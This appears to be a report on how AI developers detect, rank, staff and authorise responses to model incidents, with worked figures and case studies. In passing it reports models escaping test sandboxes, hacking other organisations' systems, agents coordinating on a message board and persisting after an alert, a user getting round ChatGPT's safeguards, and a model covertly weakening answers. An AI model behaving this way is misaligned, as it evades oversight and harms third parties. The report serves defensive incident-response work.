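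Engineers fixed or reversed the main causes between 2 and 12 September, but the routing fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. Willison (2025) noted that the Sonnet 4 fault had lasted almost a month. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems its customers use. It also promised tools for investigating feedback without weakening users' privacy.

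If a fault in almost one request in a hundred could escape the tests for weeks, a rare failure could escape them for much longer. A dangerous answer given once in a million conversations would produce no noticeable rise in complaints, especially if the recipient wanted it.

### Staff, outside researchers, reporters and affected companies

Staff can notice things that no test measures, such as GPT-4o's odd tone or the agents' message board. Their reports are easy to discount because they often start as impressions, and the recipient may have a deadline or not see why the report matters.

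Outside researchers are more independent and often have different skills. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described these actions as part of a series of cases in which models tried to compromise other organisations' systems and sometimes succeeded. Such institutes have arrangements with the developers, but an unaffiliated researcher may not know whom to contact and may fear a ban or a lawsuit just for testing the model.

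*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules of conduct for researchers and a standard form for reporting flaws. The form would make it easier for a company to reproduce a flaw and judge its importance. The paper also recommends that developers run disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, in which software companies pay people who report security faults. These programmes would cover a broad range of flaws and give researchers a legal safe harbour, a promise that the company will not take action against them for testing in good faith. Finally, the paper calls for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it concerns, because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

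The Fable 5 case supports the last proposal, since by Anthropic's account the Amazon researchers' finding also applied to several other models. A shared channel would have brought the finding to all the developers concerned. A standard form makes each report quicker to check, but the proposals would probably also increase the number of reports to read, many of them duplicates or mistakes.

Reporters tend to learn of failures late, after someone has been hurt or a source has decided to talk, but they can obtain material that a company has kept private. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed an American journalist who had published some of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. He said the conversations showed that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. The public learned of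 this from a magazine, though a company might expect to find it in its own records.

Public databases can help a response team keep up with press coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news stories into AI incidents, AI hazards and "complementary information". The OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) classes the controlled release of Mythos 5 as complementary information because the coverage gave no sign of harm or malfunction. The monitor can only include what the press has already reported.

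A developer that waits for victims to complain will hear mostly from those with capable security teams. Companies harmed by a model have the strongest reason to notice, but they don't always do so. Hugging Face, a technology company with good monitoring, did notice, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that intrusions by Anthropic's models into three other organisations went undetected until Anthropic's own review.

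### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate classifier can produce almost nothing but false alarms if the problem it is meant to detect is rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that people hold 100 million conversations with a model each day and 100 of them are serious. If the classifier flags 95% of the serious conversations and 0.1% of the rest, it will correctly flag 95 conversations a day and wrongly flag about 100,000.

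The detector correctly flags 95 of the 100 harmful conversations, but it also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,900 harmless ones, or about 100,000. Only about one alert in 1,050 is real. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes almost 16,700 hours, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts.

In a second stage, a slower and more capable model could read each flagged conversation in full, along with the user's recent history. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 real alerts and 1,000 false ones would remain, so roughly one alert in 13 would be real. Twenty-three people could review them all in a day.

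| Illustrative daily figures | Real alerts | False alarms | Share that are real | Serious conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 5 |
| With a second stage that keeps 1% of false alarms | 86 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 | 14 |
| With a second stage that keeps 10% of false alarms | 86 | 10,000 | 1 in 118 | 14 |

The second stage makes the work manageable, but the system misses 14 serious conversations a day instead of five. In the last row of the table, the second model makes many of the same mistakes as the first. If both confuse crime fiction with planning, the second will pass on much of the fiction that the first flagged. A developer therefore gains more from a second stage that uses different evidence, such as the user's history, than from adding a similar classifier.

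Checking a random sample of the dismissed alerts catches few of the real ones. In the example, the second stage dismisses about 99,000 alerts a day, of which nine or ten are real. Reviewers who read 1,000 of the dismissed alerts each day would find a real one about once every ten days. They would eventually learn that the second stage was making mistakes, but this would do little for the people affected in the meantime.

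The calculation also shows why a company might tolerate a classifier that misses some cases. If engineers make it sensitive enough to flag 99 serious conversations instead of 95, and this raises the false-alarm rate to 1%, they get four more real alerts and 900,000 more false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many alerts the second stage can handle and how bad the four cases are.

### What "tens of thousands of incidents" counted

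The figure Mills reported in September 2026 resembles a count of alerts more than of incidents. Her unnamed sources described occasions when a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included failed and successful attempts, in both internal testing and real use. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and the sources expected the total to grow. Fewer would have needed a coordinated response, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many.

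Some of the episodes came from tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox, a closed testing environment, in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not complete without escaping. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs, and her sources said companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The rate comes from one hostile test, so it can't be applied to all the others, but it shows how a company could accumulate thousands of episodes without any customer being affected.

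Anthropic considered all of these escape attempts low in severity. According to a Russian-language account of the model's documentation, *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), the model had crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done. In a different simulation, staff gave it what looked like login details for a public software registry, and it took potentially harmful actions in about half of the runs. A response team can learn very little about where to start from a total that weights both kinds of episode equally.

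### Ranking reports by severity

The team needs a severity scale to decide what to handle first. Microsoft recommends weighing the setting in which a company uses the model, the people affected and the nature of the content. A scale for general use also needs to cover how fast the problem is growing and how certain it is that the problem exists. The example below scores five factors from 0 to 3.

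| Score | Harm | Reach | Difficulty of reversal | Rate of spread | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Annoyance | One person | Undone at once | Not growing | Bare claim |
| 1 | Lost work or a small loss of money | Up to 100 people | Undone within days | Grows over weeks | Plausible, but evidence is incomplete |
| 2 | Injury, or a serious loss or security breach | Up to 100,000 people | Only partly undone | Grows over days | Logs or a second source support it |
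| 3 | Death or damage on a large scale | More than 100,000 people | Permanent | Grows within hours | Reproduced or confirmed |

The first example is a report of Anthropic's routing fault at the end of August 2025, scored as if engineers had already confirmed it. The second is a hypothetical report from a reviewer who finds a user describing gun violence over several days and cannot tell whether it is fantasy or a plan.

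| Report | Harm | Reach | Difficulty of reversal | Rate of spread | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing fault | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Possible plan for violence | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The routing fault has the higher total, so a team that followed the totals would deal with poor answers before a possible killing. One problem is that doubt about a report lowers its total just as a smaller harm would. Without the confidence score, the two reports tie at 7, which still seems wrong. Adding scores lets many small harms outweigh a few deaths, and a company may reasonably refuse that trade-off.

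A simple correction is to give any report that scores 3 for both harm and difficulty of reversal top priority for review, whatever its total. Confidence in the evidence then affects what the team does, but no longer how soon it reviews the report. Someone senior should examine a possible killing within the hour even if the evidence is weak, though the team might not call the police yet. Engineers who have strong evidence of a routing fault can reverse the change without waking anyone.

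Even a corrected scale will mislead a team that ranks a problem only once. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that both companies' incidents in the summer of 2026 had gone further than the companies first disclosed. The harm score can reflect only what the team knows, which is often very little on the first day. Responders should therefore set a time to rank each open case again, and rank it sooner if new evidence arrives.

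Scores based on results also undervalue near misses. An agent that leaves its sandbox and touches nothing has done no harm, and Anthropic's low ranking of such cases is reasonable if the ranking only decides how urgently to respond. But the same tendency could be dangerous in an agent with better tools. The agents' message board would have scored close to zero on results alone when OpenAI's staff first saw it. A team could keep a separate list of behaviour that caused no harm but would be dangerous elsewhere, and pass it to the researchers who study the model.

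Companies may also want software to do the first ranking. Sheahan had AI judges score misalignment from 0 to 7 and compared their scores with those of human experts. More capable judges agreed with the experts more closely. Such judges could help order a long queue, but even if they agree with experts on average, they could still wrongly score the rare case that matters most.

### The threshold in the Tumbler Ridge case

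On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reported that the victims were her mother and half-brother, at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence. It considered telling the police but decided not to.

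OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers then examined it. OpenAI concluded that the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which the company required for a referral to the police, according to its statement in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

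About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do at the time, and some urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The leaders declined. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) also reports OpenAI's defence that it had no duty to warn the police and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

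A better classifier would not have changed the June decision, because the software found the account, people read it, and the case reached managers who could have acted. The managers applied a threshold that required evidence of planning, and the evidence they had fell short of it. Under the illustrative scale above, the account would have gone straight to a senior reviewer, roughly as it did.

Detection did fail later, when the shooter opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first, and the company's system for recognising banned users did not identify it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy acknowledged that the company discovered the second account only after police had released the shooter's name (O’Leary, 2026).

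The letter also said that OpenAI had begun working "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and had made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible. A referral still requires an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI can now find one even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

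Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the change and received no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). The date matters because "several months" before the letter would put the change before the attack. If so, OpenAI already had criteria that would have led it to refer the account, and apparently did not apply them to its record of that account. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said that Altman had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new standard. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). A company that lowers a threshold ought to routinely check its closed cases, starting with those its staff disagreed about.

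OpenAI argues that a low threshold would harm people who were never going to hurt anyone. An unannounced police visit can be distressing, particularly for a young person and their family, and it discloses conversations that the user thought were private. For similar reasons, the company has said it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

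The illustrative figures show that this objection is serious. The second stage left 1,000 false alarms a day. If human reviewers correctly dismissed 98% of those and referred the rest, police would still receive 20 mistaken referrals a day, or 7,300 a year, and some of the resulting visits could go badly. But the company would also refer many of the 86 real cases a day, some of which might otherwise end in deaths. Whether referrals do more good than harm depends on how often people who write such things go on to act, and O'Leary's letter gives no figure for how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without violence following.

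The case suggests that OpenAI relied too heavily on a choice between banning a user and calling the police, though one terrible case cannot settle where the threshold should be. A case that divides the reviewers could go to an outside expert on threats, who might ask for more of the account's history or recommend watching for a new account. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts who help with difficult cases. It also said in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. These measures intrude less on privacy than a police visit, so a company can justify them on weaker evidence.

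There is a separate dispute over who should set the threshold. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said companies cannot be trusted to set their own thresholds and called for one national standard. CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reported that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols by April 2026. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, but The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had gone to court over an order to produce documents.

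Outsiders may soon be able to judge the June 2025 decision. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reported that she allowed the removal of practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and set 8 December as the date for filing the rest publicly.

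## Who is on the team and how it is staffed

Someone has to take charge of each serious report that a reviewer passes on. At night this is likely to be an on-call engineer who knows the service well but has no training in biology, law or psychology. People with that training work in other departments, so the company needs to decide who does what before an alert arrives.

### Where the command structure comes from

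Firefighters created the Incident Command System in 1968 to manage wildfires. It gives people who may never have worked together a shared set of roles and one line of command. Brent Chapman, who built Google's version, had been a search and rescue pilot and an emergency dispatcher, according to his speaker biography for *Incident Command for IT*.

Google's *Incident Response* explains that whoever declares an incident normally becomes its commander and fills each role until someone else takes it over. An operations lead works on the fault, and a communications lead keeps everyone informed. Google's *Managing Incidents* adds a planning role for someone who arranges handovers and tracks temporary changes that engineers must later reverse.

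Google also describes an incident in which the team adopted this structure late. Customers in Europe could not create new clusters, the groups of machines on which they run software. The on-call engineer in London declared an incident 25 minutes after the first alert but did not divide up the work, so the first responders investigated separately. After two and a half hours, a dozen people had found neither a cause nor a fix. The engineer then handed command to a more experienced colleague in Seattle, who made her operations lead, put someone else in charge of communications and had that person call for more experts. One of the experts noticed the decisive clue, and the team had a plausible cause within the hour. The failure still lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes. Google also blames poor logs and the lack of a quick general fix, so better command would have solved only part of the problem.

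A command structure helps only after someone declares an incident. Google advises declaring one if a second team has to help, customers can see the fault, or an hour of concentrated work has not solved it. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 may have met none of these conditions, because customers saw nothing and responders traced the traffic to a known test. An AI developer probably also needs to declare an incident when a model has gone outside its permitted limits, even if someone can explain how.

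### Roles in a live incident

The table sets out one way to divide the work. The first two roles and the communications role follow Google's practice, and the record-keeper comes from PagerDuty, a company that makes software for alerting on-call staff. The other roles are additions for an AI company. O'Brien and colleagues recommend including AI developers, lawyers and outside experts, whose duties each company would define in its response plan.

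| Role | Main task | What the person hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Sets priorities, assigns work and follows the whole response | Tasks to each lead, and a full briefing to the next commander |
| Technical lead | Directs the engineers who change the system | Possible fixes and their risks, to the commander |
| Model-behaviour specialist | Works out what triggers the behaviour and whether other models share it | Test cases to the technical lead, and the likely extent of the problem to the commander |
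| Domain expert (biology, cyber or mental health) | Judges what harm the output or action could do | A view of severity to the commander, and warning signs to reviewers |
| Communications lead | Keeps staff, customers and the public informed | Outside questions and new reports, to the commander |
| Lawyer | Identifies duties to report and to keep evidence | Deadlines to the commander, and instructions on evidence to the record-keeper |
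| Record-keeper | Logs each action, who took it and when | A timeline to the next shift and the post-incident review |

One person can fill several of these roles in the first minutes, but not both commander and technical lead. In Great Circle Associates' *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018), a practitioner with experience at Google calls that combination "a recipe for trouble". The two jobs need different kinds of attention, and people find it hard to switch between them.

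Google illustrates the danger with a fictional outage in which an engineer is too absorbed in the fault to coordinate anyone, and a well-meaning colleague brings down the remaining servers by making a change without telling her. Google allows only the operations team to change the system during an incident. For an AI developer, the rule should also cover system prompts and safety classifiers, because if a researcher edits the prompt while engineers roll back the model, nobody will know which change worked.

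The model-behaviour specialist investigates why a model did something, whereas the engineers may be satisfied once they have closed the gap it used. OpenAI's responders closed such a gap in early July 2026, and the agents soon found another. Engineers can see that a model has given forbidden laboratory instructions, but it may take a domain expert, such as a biologist, to tell whether the instructions would work. That judgement could decide whether the company works overnight on a filter or asks for authority to withdraw the model.

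Long incidents need more than one person in each role. During an incident in October 2017 that lasted over ten hours, PagerDuty changed its commander and on-call engineers every four hours, which let people rest and brought in new ideas, according to the company's account published by Google. At that rate, a ten-hour incident needs three commanders. Google asks the outgoing commander to tell the successor explicitly that they are now in command, and to stay on the call until the successor confirms it.

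### Three ways to organise the team

The security operations centre that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023 would analyse logs, collect intelligence on how people get round safeguards, and respond to incidents. The people who spot problems would sit beside those who deal with them, and the centre would be staffed around the clock, so it would usually be the fastest arrangement at night. It would also be fairly independent of product teams, since in the paper's hypothetical cases the centre's manager takes serious matters to the head of information security. Its weak point is expertise, because analysts need help from developers who know the application, at least to set alerts at a useful sensitivity, and a security department may treat strange model behaviour as just another intrusion.

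A small permanent core would have a few full-time commanders and technical leads who take turns on call and bring in specialists from other departments. Reaching people takes time. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. But the same few people handle every serious incident, so they get better at it, and they can call on experts. The core can also report to an executive who is not responsible for the product. However, the borrowed specialists return to their own managers afterwards, which could make them reluctant to say that a colleague's launch caused the harm.

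PagerDuty began with a permanent commander for the whole company and specific engineers for each service. It changed its process as it grew to more than 400 employees and dozens of engineering teams, and by 2017 its commanders took turns being on call.

With a distributed rota, each team answers alerts about its own systems, and commanders come from a shared list. An ordinary fault quickly reaches someone who knows the system. But nobody has the permanent job of connecting unusual findings from different teams. Also, the engineer who judges whether a launch caused harm may work for the manager who approved the launch.

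Google reduces that conflict by keeping its reliability engineers separate from its developers. In extreme cases the engineers can "give back the pager", leaving the developers to answer every alert about a system until it meets the engineers' standards (Google). A similar right would give an AI response team some leverage over a product team that kept causing incidents.

The permanent core looks like the best choice for most developers, provided that an existing security centre watches alerts overnight and wakes the commander. A company with several serious incidents a day would need more responders awake. The evidence for this is thin, because Google and PagerDuty describe what they do without comparing it with the alternatives.

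### How many people it takes

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, illness and training take up six weeks a year, each person works 1,840 hours, and covering the year's 8,760 hours takes 4.8 people. Half an hour of overlap at each of three daily shift changes raises the figure to 5.1. The company therefore needs either five people working a little overtime or six people.

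On-call duty takes fewer people because they can sleep or do other work until an alert arrives. Google limits on-call duty to 25% of a reliability engineer's time. With two people on call at once and week-long shifts, a team at one site needs at least eight engineers, each on call one week in four.

Google sets a minimum of six engineers per site for a two-site team, or 12 in all. If each site covers half the day, every engineer is on call for 12 hours a day, one week in three, or about 17% of all hours. Google prefers this arrangement when there is enough work to justify it, because sites in different time zones can avoid night shifts, which harm people's health. However, it requires more coordination between sites.

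The next table applies these figures to an AI developer that wants eight roles on call at all hours: a commander, a technical lead, a model-behaviour specialist, experts in biology, cybersecurity and mental health, a communications lead and a lawyer. The commander picks a record-keeper from whoever is present. Under Google's limit, each role needs four people, and the table does not include backups.

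| Form | Full-time responders | Other staff on call one week in four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations centre with a commander and an analyst awake at all hours | 11 | 28 | 39 |
| Permanent core with a commander and a technical lead on call | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Distributed rota | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The centre has only three more full-time responders than the core, but they spend nearly all their working hours on watch. The core's eight people spend a quarter of their time on call, which leaves the equivalent of about six full-time people for follow-up, drills and improving tools. A distributed rota saves the eight full-time salaries but still needs eight people willing to answer calls at night.

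The expert roles may be the hardest to fill, since a developer may not employ four biologists who can assess a dangerous answer. O'Brien and colleagues expect some incidents to need expertise from outside the company, and a developer could fill one of these roles through a standing contract.

Staffing also depends on the number of incidents. Google finds that an incident takes six hours on average, including follow-up, so it allows at most two per 12-hour shift. A single rota can therefore handle four a day. That average comes from software outages, and failures of AI models may take much longer. For example, OpenAI found another copy of its research model still running ten days after the alert of 19 July.

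Overloaded responders also make worse decisions. Google warns that an engineer who receives the same alert for the fourth time in a week will be tempted to assume it has the same cause as before.

### What companies say they have

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety and surveys them. In one survey question, companies indicate which elements of an emergency response they have from a list. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) includes three answers to this question.

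- Z.ai, a Chinese developer, claimed every element. These include a plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, at least one full live drill in the past year, and a tested ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours.
- OpenAI ticked none of the listed elements and wrote its own description, which mentions response leads, on-call rotations across functions and thresholds for escalation. It does not mention a live drill.
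- Anthropic referred readers to its policy documents.

Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey, but neither has an answer listed under this question. The other four companies did not return it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute let companies skip questions, so a missing answer does not prove that a company lacks a response team.

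The answers, all self-reported, had hardly changed since the 2025 survey, in which OpenAI used much the same wording and Z.ai claimed the same elements (Future of Life Institute). The institute's reviewers credit Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but they relied on documents and survey answers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the grades do not come from an independent audit.

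The staffing figures offer a rough check on Z.ai's claim. The company told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre has "10+" technical staff. A roster with two on-call seats would need eight people, which is feasible but would occupy most of the centre's technical staff unless engineers from elsewhere in the company shared it. Keeping two seats occupied around the clock would take all ten and a little overtime.

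OpenAI had on-call staff in June 2026, but they advised letting the ExploitGym test continue. A company can therefore answer the survey truthfully and still handle an incident badly, because the question does not cover what responders know or when they must stop something.

### Drills

Serious incidents are rare enough that responders forget what to do. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who spend too long away from a system become overconfident or underconfident, and the gaps in their knowledge go unnoticed until something breaks. A quiet week on call gives them little practice, so companies also run drills with simulated emergencies.

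The exercises vary in realism. In Google's "Wheel of Misfortune", staff role-play the response to an incident, often one that colleagues have already solved. Google also runs a company-wide exercise each year, which lasts several days and adds practical tests of real systems. PagerDuty has a weekly session, "Failure Friday", in which engineers deliberately break something and a trainee usually acts as commander (Google). Teams can find out through discussion whether people know whom to call, but they have to perform a rollback to learn whether it works.

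Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year on a failure specific to AI, such as a new kind of harm or one with no clear cause. That seems too few. If eight core members took turns commanding a yearly exercise, each would command one every eight years, compared with every eight months if exercises were monthly. A company could also follow Google's suggestion and treat some minor incidents as major ones, which takes less work than inventing new emergencies.

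O'Brien and colleagues want training to cover risks not yet identified, with general rules on severity, temporary measures and whom to tell. A useful exercise would be to give responders an alert with a plausible innocent explanation and see whether anyone asks what else it could mean.

### Exposure to harmful material

Responders to AI failures may spend hours reading descriptions of abuse, plans for violence or conversations with suicidal users. Microsoft contrasts this with analysing malicious software, which rarely causes the same distress. It recommends scheduled rotation, structured breaks and peer mentoring, and advises companies to learn from content moderators, who have long dealt with such material. It also recommends including these measures in response plans and exercises, so that managers do not drop them during a real incident.

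Microsoft accepts that breaks from harmful material reduce the team's capacity. If responders spend a quarter of each shift away from it, filling one position around the clock takes 6.8 people instead of 5.1, so the company should hire seven. Dividing the work carefully can also reduce exposure. The domain expert may have to read a whole conversation, but the communications lead can usually work from a summary.

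Google notes that stress also pushes people towards quick, habitual reactions when they need to think deliberately, and recommends clear procedures and an easy way to call for help. Google compensates staff for out-of-hours duty with money or time off, up to a limit that discourages anyone from taking on too much.

### Extra staff after a major incident

A team sized for an ordinary month cannot also rebuild a company's defences after a major incident, because that work can take many more people. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) describes the company's response after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to other work, nearly 19 times the number of people in the illustrative core.

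Reports differ on when Anthropic reassigned the staff. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a temporary move to security, reliability and privacy work during an earlier company-wide effort. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as a current secondment, mainly to security. Anthropic may therefore have begun the reassignment well before it told the public.

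On either account, the engineers worked more on strengthening systems than on answering alerts. That is a sensible use of people who know the company's software but have never worked on an incident. To answer alerts, they would need training and supervision when the core team had least time to provide it. Google lends an overloaded response team only one experienced engineer.

Borrowed staff are also temporary. Their old teams will want them back, and any monitoring or access controls they build will need permanent owners. A company that repeatedly has to borrow engineers for the same work should probably hire more people to do it.

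## Who may restrict or withdraw a model

An incident commander can assign engineers and set priorities, but does not necessarily have the authority to switch off a product that millions of people use. Withdrawal costs the company money and breaks its customers' software, so senior managers will want a say, but they may be unreachable in the middle of the night. A company therefore has to decide in advance which restrictions its responders may impose on their own.

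### Three levels of authority

The *CSIRT Handbook* (2003), a guide to running computer security response teams by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, distinguishes three levels of authority a team may have over the people it serves. A team with full authority can take any necessary action on their behalf. A team with shared authority takes part in their decisions but cannot dictate them. A team with no authority can only advise.

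The handbook's example is a serious security flaw for which a patch exists. With full authority, the team can order everyone off the network until they install the patch, and disconnect anyone who refuses. With shared authority, it can urge people to disconnect and help them do it. Without authority, it can pass on the warning and try to persuade people to install the patch.

Suppose that an AI developer's agents have started deleting customers' files, and the response team suspects a new tool that lets them edit documents.

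| Authority | What the team can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Turn off the tool for every customer, or withdraw the model | One mistaken responder interrupts a service that millions use |
| Shared | Decide together with the product's managers | The agents go on deleting files during the discussion |
| None | Warn the managers and recommend a restriction | The managers decline, or read the warning too late |

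The expert testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update could report them but had no authority to stop the launch.

An AI response team may have different authority over product managers inside the company than over customers outside it. For example, it may be able to cut off any customer within seconds but need a manager's agreement first. CMU/SEI also mentions a less common arrangement, indirect authority, in which a team can pressure others but not command them. A large network provider can have this authority over a smaller internet company that depends on it. An AI developer may have only indirect authority over a partner that holds the model's weights and runs its own copy.

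According to the handbook, a team without senior management's backing will struggle to get recognition and resources, and even a team with full authority has to earn trust. Trust matters at an AI developer because product staff who expect the team to overreact may delay telling it about a problem.

None of the three levels suits every decision about a widely used model. Full authority makes sense for small measures that the team can reverse in minutes. A withdrawal that lasts for weeks affects the whole company, so its executives should share in the decision.

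### What the response plan should settle

O'Brien and colleagues want the response plan to state who has authority over each deployment correction, so that corrections happen when, and only when, the company needs them. They leave others to decide how to divide that authority, but discuss how much to automate, how widely to share the power to stop a model, and how to make the plan binding.

Software should act without human approval when people would be too slow. For example, a filter should automatically block instructions for designing a new pathogen, because the damage may be done once the user has the text. But people also need a way to act when something looks wrong and no preset threshold covers it.

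The paper's hypothetical night-time incident combines an automatic rule with a human decision. A model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions, and the rule shuts off access for all but a few essential customers once users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. The security team's leader later consults the plan and shuts the model down completely, without waking an executive. The example also shows that automatic rules can take effect late. Only about a tenth of the faulty answers reach a person who could mark them, so if the 3% is a share of all responses, about 30% of responses must be faulty before the rule applies.

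The paper's example of shared authority is the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line. Amazon adapted the idea so that customer support staff could withdraw a product after reports of defects.

Suppose that three people judge an alert independently, and that each recognises a real emergency 90% of the time and mistakes a harmless event for an emergency 5% of the time. If any one of them can stop the model, as with an Andon cord, they will stop it in 99.9% of real emergencies, but also in 14% of harmless events. If all three must agree, they will almost never stop it by mistake, but they will miss 27% of real emergencies. An Andon cord therefore suits measures that do little harm when they turn out to be unnecessary.

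A plan also has little value if executives can ignore it during an incident. O'Brien and colleagues suggest building some responses into software and backing others with public commitments, penalties or law. They also want a chain of command for when the top decision-makers are unavailable.

### When to restrict before the facts are known

Responders usually have to act before they know whether a problem is real. Let p be the probability that it is real, h the harm it would do per hour, and c the loss from restricting the model for an hour. If the company leaves the model alone, the expected harm is p × h per hour. If it restricts the model, it loses c per hour whether or not the problem is real. It should therefore restrict the model while it investigates if p is greater than c/h.

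Suppose withdrawal costs $50,000 an hour and a real problem would do $2 million of harm an hour. The threshold for withdrawal is then a 2.5% chance of a real problem (50,000 ÷ 2,000,000). A team that sees a 5% chance should withdraw the model, even though there is probably no real problem.

Often the team has a narrower option, such as turning off one tool. Suppose this prevents 80% of the harm at 10% of the cost of full withdrawal, or $5,000 an hour. If the problem is real, $400,000 an hour of harm remains. The narrower option is better than doing nothing once p passes about 0.3%, because the expected harm it prevents then exceeds $5,000 an hour. Full withdrawal costs another $45,000 an hour and prevents the remaining $400,000 of harm, so it becomes the better choice only when p passes 45,000 ÷ 400,000, or about 11%.

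| Chance that the problem is real | Expected cost per hour: no restriction | Narrow measure | Full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $5,400 | $50,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $9,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 | $85,000 | $50,000 |

The narrow measure also makes it cheaper to wait for a decision. At a 20% chance, each hour spent looking for an executive who can approve withdrawal costs $350,000 if the model is unrestricted, but $35,000 if the narrow measure is in place. This is a good reason to let the on-call responder impose narrow measures without approval. O'Brien and colleagues don't calculate these costs, but they similarly recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

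The 11% threshold depends heavily on how much of the harm the narrow measure removes. If it removes only half, full withdrawal becomes better at 4.5%. If it removes 95%, the threshold rises to 45%. Responders may not know in the first hour how well the measure is working, so they should check soon.

Narrow measures can also provoke a backlash if customers discover them for themselves. *Grounded*, in the newsletter aicentral, describes a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that, without telling users, gave weaker answers to requests it classified as work on building advanced language models. Anthropic had disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page document. Developers were angry, and within two days the company apologised and promised to make such restrictions visible. The safeguard was part of the launch, not a response to an incident, but a response team that secretly weakened a model could expect the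 same reaction.

### What the calculation leaves out

In the example, the narrow measure is the best choice whenever the probability of the problem is between 0.3% and 11%. Responders therefore do not have to tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance, which nobody can do in the middle of the night. They need only judge whether the problem is very unlikely, possible or fairly likely.

The harm may not arrive at a steady rate. If someone obtains a usable weapon design, most of the damage may follow from one answer, and withdrawing the model an hour later will not undo it. Automated systems can also fail fast. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2012 fault in trading software that cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. At that rate of harm, a restriction costing $50,000 an hour would be worthwhile even if the chance of a real problem were only about one in 9,000.

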